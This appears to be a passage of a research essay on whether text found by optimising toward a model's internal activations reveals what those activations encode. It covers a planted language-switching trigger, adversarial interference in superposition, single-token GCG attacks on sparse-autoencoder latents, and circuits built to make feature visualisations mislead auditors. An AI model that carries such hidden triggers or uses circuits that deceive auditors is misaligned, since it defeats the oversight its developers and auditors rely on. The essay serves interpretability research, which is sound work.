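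Even so, the model may not fully represent the content when it finishes reading the garbled text. In a few examples, Duan and colleagues found that the hidden states for garbled and original passages became much more similar once the model read the relevant words of the question. The question seems to help the model assemble the keywords. A search that targets the state at the end of the passage might therefore treat the two versions as quite different.

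For the second reading, the clearest causal evidence comes from a trigger that a model's developers planted. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. Classifiers that recognise ordinary French at every layer labelled the triggered text as English through much of the second half of the network. But corrupting the last token's state at any layer stopped the switch, so the signal was present at every layer in a form the classifiers failed to detect. The last layer's feed-forward network then converted it into French, accounting for about 62% of the effect. The same output can therefore come from very different middle-layer states. However, this route was created by training, so a search through ordinary models may not find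 similar ones.

Readable prompts can also work without mentioning the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for instructions about tone, persona or ritual that improve a model's accuracy, and filtered out any that used vocabulary from the task. With Qwen3.5-27B, these prompts averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for a method that openly optimises prompts for each task. This shows that one can't infer what a prompt says from its effect. It is weaker evidence about evil twins, because a twin has to supply the topic itself, while these prompts only had to change how the model dealt with a benchmark question that already supplied the content.

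Both readings can be true of the same string. In the prompt about autoimmune disease, two keywords supply the topic and "they" sets up the grammar of the continuation, although no sentence connects them. On present evidence, the content reading explains the garbled passages and the twins that keep recognisable words better than it explains twins like the one that begins "Bee Squeak".

Editing the twins would help distinguish between the readings. For example, one could replace "két" in the soil prompt with the Hungarian word for "three" and see whether the model lists three ways. One could also test the route by copying the twin's middle-layer states into a run on the original prompt, a few positions at a time, and checking where the responses begin to change.

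## Whether the text found shows what the activation encodes

Evil twins lead to nearly the same output as a readable prompt while looking nothing like it, and something similar can happen with activations. Suppose a search finds a text about magnets that strongly activates a latent, and a researcher concludes that the latent encodes magnets. This conclusion relies on three premises:

1. The text produces the target activation.
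2. Whatever produces this activation has the property that the activation encodes.
3. The property that a reader sees in the text is that property.

Running the exact tokens the search found through the model is enough to check the first premise. The search works with token IDs, so if someone copies its result as ordinary text, the tokenizer may split the text differently and the activation may change.

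How hard it is to defend the other two premises depends on what "encodes" means. If an activation encodes whatever all the texts that produce it have in common, as in the account by Huang and colleagues, the second premise is true by definition. But the common property may be a strange one that nobody would guess from a single text, such as "mentions magnets or mixes Russian with computer code". If an activation instead encodes the property it normally indicates in ordinary text, a reader is more likely to recognise that property, but the second premise can be false, because adversarial inputs may produce the activation without having the property.

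### Interference between features

One source of adversarial inputs is the way models store features. A model with more features than dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular, so a state that contains one feature also scores on others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature $j$ as

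$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $a_j$ is the feature's true strength and each direction $v$ has length 1. The sum is called interference.

Suppose a state has two numbers, and two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.954), so the cosine between them is 0.3. One text contains only the first feature, at strength 2, and another contains only the second, at strength 10.

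| Text contains | State | Reading on the first feature | Reading on the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature at 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.6 |
| Second feature at 10 | (3, 9.5) | 3 | 10 |

A search for text that activates the first feature would prefer the text that doesn't contain it.

However, interference from one other feature is limited. In this example it is 30% of the second feature's strength, so that feature would need a strength of 67 to produce a higher reading than a text that contains the first feature at 20. Weak readings are easier to produce by accident than strong ones, and Cardoso and colleagues also expect interference between latents to matter most at low activations.

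Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that many small contributions can also add up. Suppose that 100 other features are active at strength 1, each with a cosine of 0.03 or −0.03 with the target. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, typically adding up to about 0.3. If a search finds text that activates 100 features whose cosines are all positive, they add up to 3. A model can learn a negative bias, say −0.5, that suppresses the ordinary interference, but this still leaves 2.5 of the 3. Interference is small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but a search can find combinations that never occur naturally.

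An SAE can also reduce interference by reading a feature with a vector other than the feature's own direction. In the two-number example, the vector (1, −0.31) gives a reading of 1 for each unit of the first feature and 0 for the second. But when there are far more features than dimensions, a vector generally can't be perpendicular to the directions of all the other features, so some interference remains.

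The experimental evidence comes mostly from very small networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that a network's vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as it began to store more features than it had dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units, and vulnerability again tended to rise with the number stored per dimension. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, the networks stored fewer features. Stevinson and colleagues used the feature directions to predict the most effective change to the input, and the changes found by an ordinary gradient attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction.

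They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the only cause. Both groups also found signs of the same mechanism in image classifiers, although Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real model to test its effect. None of these experiments used text. A text search is more constrained than an attack on an image because it can activate only the combinations of features that some sequence of tokens produces.

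### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* how much the features read from a text can change when a single token changes. They tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on 200 pairs of unrelated texts from each of four datasets, including news headlines, film reviews and harmful requests. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the latents from the last hidden state.

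They adapted GCG to change one token of the first text in each pair. They attacked each position separately, also tried adding a token at the end, and averaged the results. In one version they tried to make the text's most active latents match those of the unrelated text, and in another they tried to make them differ from the text's original ones. They measured overlap, the share of the most active latents that two texts have in common.

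The change nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text, which started below 30% in most of the tests. When the aim was to move away from the original, the overlap with it fell to between 20% and 30%. In attacks on single latents, the researchers could switch more than 60% of the selected latents on or off, and about 90% when the aim was only to switch them off. They consistently failed only at switching on the latents with the lowest activations, many of which probably never fire on any input.

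Three of their examples were:

| Original | Changed token | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Federated sales decline in August | "sales" to "defenses" | Overlap with "Legendary double for El Guerrouj" rises from 27% to 61% |
| Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views | "Depot" to "UITableView" | Overlap with the original falls from 100% to 24% |
| Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut | "bounce" to "estate" | A latent rises from 9,715th to 9th place |

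It isn't clear that the SAE was wrong in all of these cases. The unrelated text is a sports headline, and "Defenses" would suit a sports headline. "UITableView" is a programming name, so a latent for computer code should arguably fire. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, but one word can make up a fifth of a headline.

In one check by Li and colleagues, a language model replaced one word with a synonym. The overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, but no selected latent switched on or off. So the overlap can fall even without an attack, while single latents are fairly stable under ordinary rewording. Another check used linear classifiers trained on the model's hidden states to detect a broad property, such as whether a headline is about business. After the attack, the classifiers missed this property at most 4.5 percentage points more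 often. Li and colleagues infer that the attack barely changed the model's own representation. However, a classifier for business news could still work well if the attack had added a second topic.

The clearest error involves a labelled latent in Gemma 2 9B that fires on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". One of its strongest examples describes a man who has been stabbed several times and hurls a radio at a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at "hurled", although the word and the action were still there. A latent can therefore be inactive when the property it usually detects is present. Inferring what an activation encodes from found text risks the opposite error, where the latent fires without that property. The attacks that switched latents on may include such cases, but it is hard to tell because the researchers don't say what those latents normally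 detect.

### Earlier warnings from image models

Researchers who visualised features of image models met these problems before text search became common. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations mislead on purpose. One of their units responds to feathers in natural images, but optimising an image for it produces a donut. It works as follows:

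1. A classifier examines the input and decides whether it is a natural image or an optimised one. It was right 99.5% of the time.
2. If the image is natural, the classifier blocks the signal from a donut unit and lets the signal from a feather unit through.
3. If the image is optimised, it does the reverse.

Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on natural images only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second version, which needs no classifier, made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical without affecting accuracy. It relies on optimised images activating units far more strongly than natural images do.

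Somebody could attempt the same trick in a language model, which could easily recognise GCG's output because it is so improbable. An auditor who doesn't trust a model's developer therefore can't rely on the search alone. Fluent search results would be harder for the model to tell apart from normal inputs.

Most developers have no reason to build such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary network. They compared the activations from an optimised image of a class, such as cats, with those from photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images were about as similar to photographs of unrelated classes as to those of their own class. They became more similar to their own class only in the last third, so they activated the same final unit largely through different intermediate activations. The evidence for text is less direct, but Kervadec and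 colleagues found that machine-generated prompts also activated largely different units from human-written ones.

Geirhos and colleagues then proved a limit on how well a function's extremes can predict its other values. Suppose someone knows the function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them, and wants to predict its value for a new input. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a network with the same two extremes on which it does no better. This remains true even if the function is known to only rise or only fall as each input variable increases.

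The same reasoning applies to text. A latent's value on one string doesn't logically constrain its value on any other, so a latent could fire at 50 on that string and otherwise respond only to French. This is a worst case, though, and trained features are not arbitrary functions. In Cardoso and colleagues' experiment, raters could interpret most of the texts with very high activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

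### Images that match a whole layer

Maximising one unit leaves the rest of the activation free. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether matching a whole layer would solve the problem. They made metamers by starting from noise and adjusting it until its activations at one stage had a correlation close to 1 with those of a natural image or sound.

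People couldn't recognise the metamers for deep stages, although the networks still put them in the original category. The same happened with two networks that recognise spoken words. In these networks each stage receives only the output of the one before, so an input that closely matches the original at one stage also matches it at all later stages, but can differ at earlier ones.

Training the networks to resist adversarial inputs made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't eliminate the mismatch. Other networks often failed to recognise them too. This adds to the evidence in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* that much of the mismatch is specific to each network.

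Two differences make it uncertain how far this applies to text. An image can change slightly at every pixel without anyone noticing, but a reader can see every token in a text, even when the tokens make no sense together. Also, by the injectivity theorem, an exact match with a last-token state almost surely identifies the original text, so text metamers could only match that state approximately.

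Even inputs made of discrete units can differ greatly and still produce nearly the same activations. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* describes a search over networks of connected items, some of whose features can only be 0 or 1. The search found such inputs, with very different features or connections. Graph neural networks combine information from neighbouring items in ways that can discard a lot of it, so they may be more prone to this than transformers.

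### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Even if a text has the property that an activation encodes, a reader may pick out the wrong one. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how convincing a wrong reading can be. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and read the ten sentences from each that most activated a given neuron. (By "neuron" they mean one of the 768 entries of a final hidden state.)

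For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels had characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, and a researcher with only one collection would have had no reason to doubt that meaning.

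This neuron was not unusual. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them:

| Ten sentences chosen by | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Activation of a neuron | 80% |
| Score on a random direction | 82% |
| Random draw | 14% |

The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Random directions did just as well, which is the most troubling result because a clear pattern in the top sentences is then no evidence that the direction represents anything.

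Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together within each region, so the sentences farthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Third, some people see patterns more readily than others. Individual annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

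Some neurons did have consistent meanings. Across all four collections, in 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. Chance alone would produce almost no such pairs. But these trends were hard to see in the top ten sentences.

Drawing examples from a diverse collection of text reduces the risk of this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict a particular next token, and the strongest examples for each set came from at least two different parts of the Pile. It argues that these neurons are less prone to the illusion because their role depends less on context, but says the illusion could still occur if a neuron fires most strongly in only one kind of text.

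The starting text, the fluency model and any generator's training data can all bias a text search toward certain kinds of text, even though the search doesn't use a fixed collection. If every run starts from web text and rewards fluency, the results may share a style that has nothing to do with the feature. Running the same search on random directions would show how often readers find a pattern when there is probably nothing to find.

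### When the wrong sense of a word succeeds

A reader's expectations can also mislead. In the ContextBench story about a healthcare plan, a search raised the score of "rash" by making the word mean a skin condition. A reader who knew only that the score had risen might think the search had made the plan look reckless. The target in that example was an output word, but a direction inside the model that helps predict the spelling "rash" could have the same ambiguity.

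Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand to see how often this happens. EPO had inserted the target word in eight of them, used a second meaning in one and reversed a sentence with a conjunction in one. GCG had inserted the word in eight and used a second meaning in two. An example of a reversal is adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, which makes "vulnerable" a more likely continuation than "secure". Inserting the target word was much more common than the other two methods, and banning that word from the search can prevent it.

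### Two replies

One reply to these objections is that an odd trigger is a fact about the feature, and that the feature's label is often wrong rather than the search. Graham and colleagues argue that if a latent responds to a pattern of letters rather than a concept, it is useful to know that. The neuron that fires on "exmaple" does respond to misspellings, so an account of it that left them out would be incomplete.

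The reply is right when the feature is used as a detector, because someone who uses a latent to flag harmful requests needs to know everything that activates it, including interference. But the latent firing doesn't show that the model represents the property. In the two-number example, the reading along the direction (1, 0) is 3 even though the text contains none of the first feature. Later layers might read the state differently, without this error.

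If two texts produce exactly the same state at a position, later layers can't use that state to tell them apart, however important the differences look to a person. The deep metamers of Feather and colleagues are an example. These images look like noise to a person, but they give the rest of the network almost the same input as the original image would.

In a transformer, this holds only if the states at earlier positions also match, because attention could bring in differences from those positions. A near match may not be enough either, since a model's output can change abruptly between two similar states.

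A match on one feature doesn't guarantee that later layers will process two texts the same way. The states (3, 0) and (3, 9.5) both have a value of 3 on the first feature, but any later layer that uses the second number receives very different inputs. Only a part of the model that uses the first feature's direction and nothing else would receive the same input from both. A researcher who matches only a feature therefore needs other evidence that the model treats the found text as it treats ordinary text with the same activation.

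### Tests that separate the cases

A trigger that recurs in runs from different starting points is less likely to be an accident. The runs have to be separate because texts from a single EPO run are often small variations on one another, so ten of them provide little more evidence than one. ADAPT's separate groups are better suited to this check. Even separate runs share the biases of the search method, so it helps to combine GCG, beam search and passages from several text collections.

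If the text also works on a second model, that is only limited evidence that it shows what the activation encodes. Stevinson and colleagues found that adversarial attacks transferred between small networks 98% of the time when the networks' features were arranged similarly, and 5% of the time when they were arranged differently. Models trained on similar data tend to develop similar arrangements, so an adversarial input may work on both.

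Replacing each token in turn, as Thompson and colleagues do, can help distinguish a real trigger from interference. If replacing "magnet" halves the activation and replacing any other token barely changes it, the rest of the text needs no interpretation. Small effects spread across unrelated tokens would fit the interference that Gorton and Lewis describe. Looking at where the feature fires is not enough, because an earlier token may be responsible, as "Mesozoic" was for the latent that went silent at "hurled".

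**The rest of the state.** Geirhos and colleagues' comparison can be adapted to text. Let $\rho_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between the activations of two natural texts that both activate the feature, $\rho_{\text{other}}$ the average between one that does and one that doesn't, and $\rho_{\text{found}}$ the average between the found text and natural texts that activate the feature. Then

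$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{found}} - \rho_{\text{other}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{other}}}$$

is 1 if the model processes the found text like the natural ones and 0 if the text is no more similar to them than an unrelated text is. With correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, in that order, $s$ is 0.25. A low value is a warning, but an unusual text can also differ from natural ones for harmless reasons, such as its punctuation. Comparing texts of similar length and fluency would reduce this problem.

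Interference can also show up as error in an SAE's reconstruction of the state. In the two-number example, suppose the SAE reads each feature with that feature's own direction. For the text that contains only the second feature, it reads 3 for the first feature and 10 for the second. Adding the two directions in these amounts gives (6, 9.5) instead of (3, 9.5), and the extra 3 comes entirely from the false reading of the first feature. A trained SAE would correct some of this error, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that a reading is genuine.

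The most direct test of an interpretation is whether it predicts the feature's activation on text that wasn't used to form it. A researcher who thinks that a latent encodes magnets could write or collect ten texts about magnets and ten similar ones about other things, and predict which will activate it. Random guesses would get at least 18 of the 20 right about 0.02% of the time. The texts should come from several sources, since an interpretation of neuron 221 based on song titles would have done well on questions from the same website. They should also include cases where rival interpretations predict different activations. For "rash", a sentence about measles would distinguish the interpretation about the skin condition from the one about a reckless plan.

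This test can't rule out rare adversarial inputs, because twenty ordinary texts are unlikely to include one. It does show what the feature indicates in the kinds of text tested, which is enough for many purposes.

Intervening on the feature directly tests whether the model uses it, which the other tests do not. A researcher can increase the feature's activation on ordinary text and see whether the output changes as expected, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. This shows how later layers use the feature's direction but not which inputs activate it, so the researcher also needs to remove the feature while the model processes the found text.

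In the two-number example, removing a reading of 3 from the state (3, 0) leaves (0, 0). Removing it from (3, 9.5) leaves (0, 9.5), which still has a reading of 9.1 on the second feature, so the model would probably continue much as before. If removing a latent changes the output on ordinary passages about magnets but not on the text the search found, the latent's high value on the found text was probably due to interference, or something else in that text determined the output.
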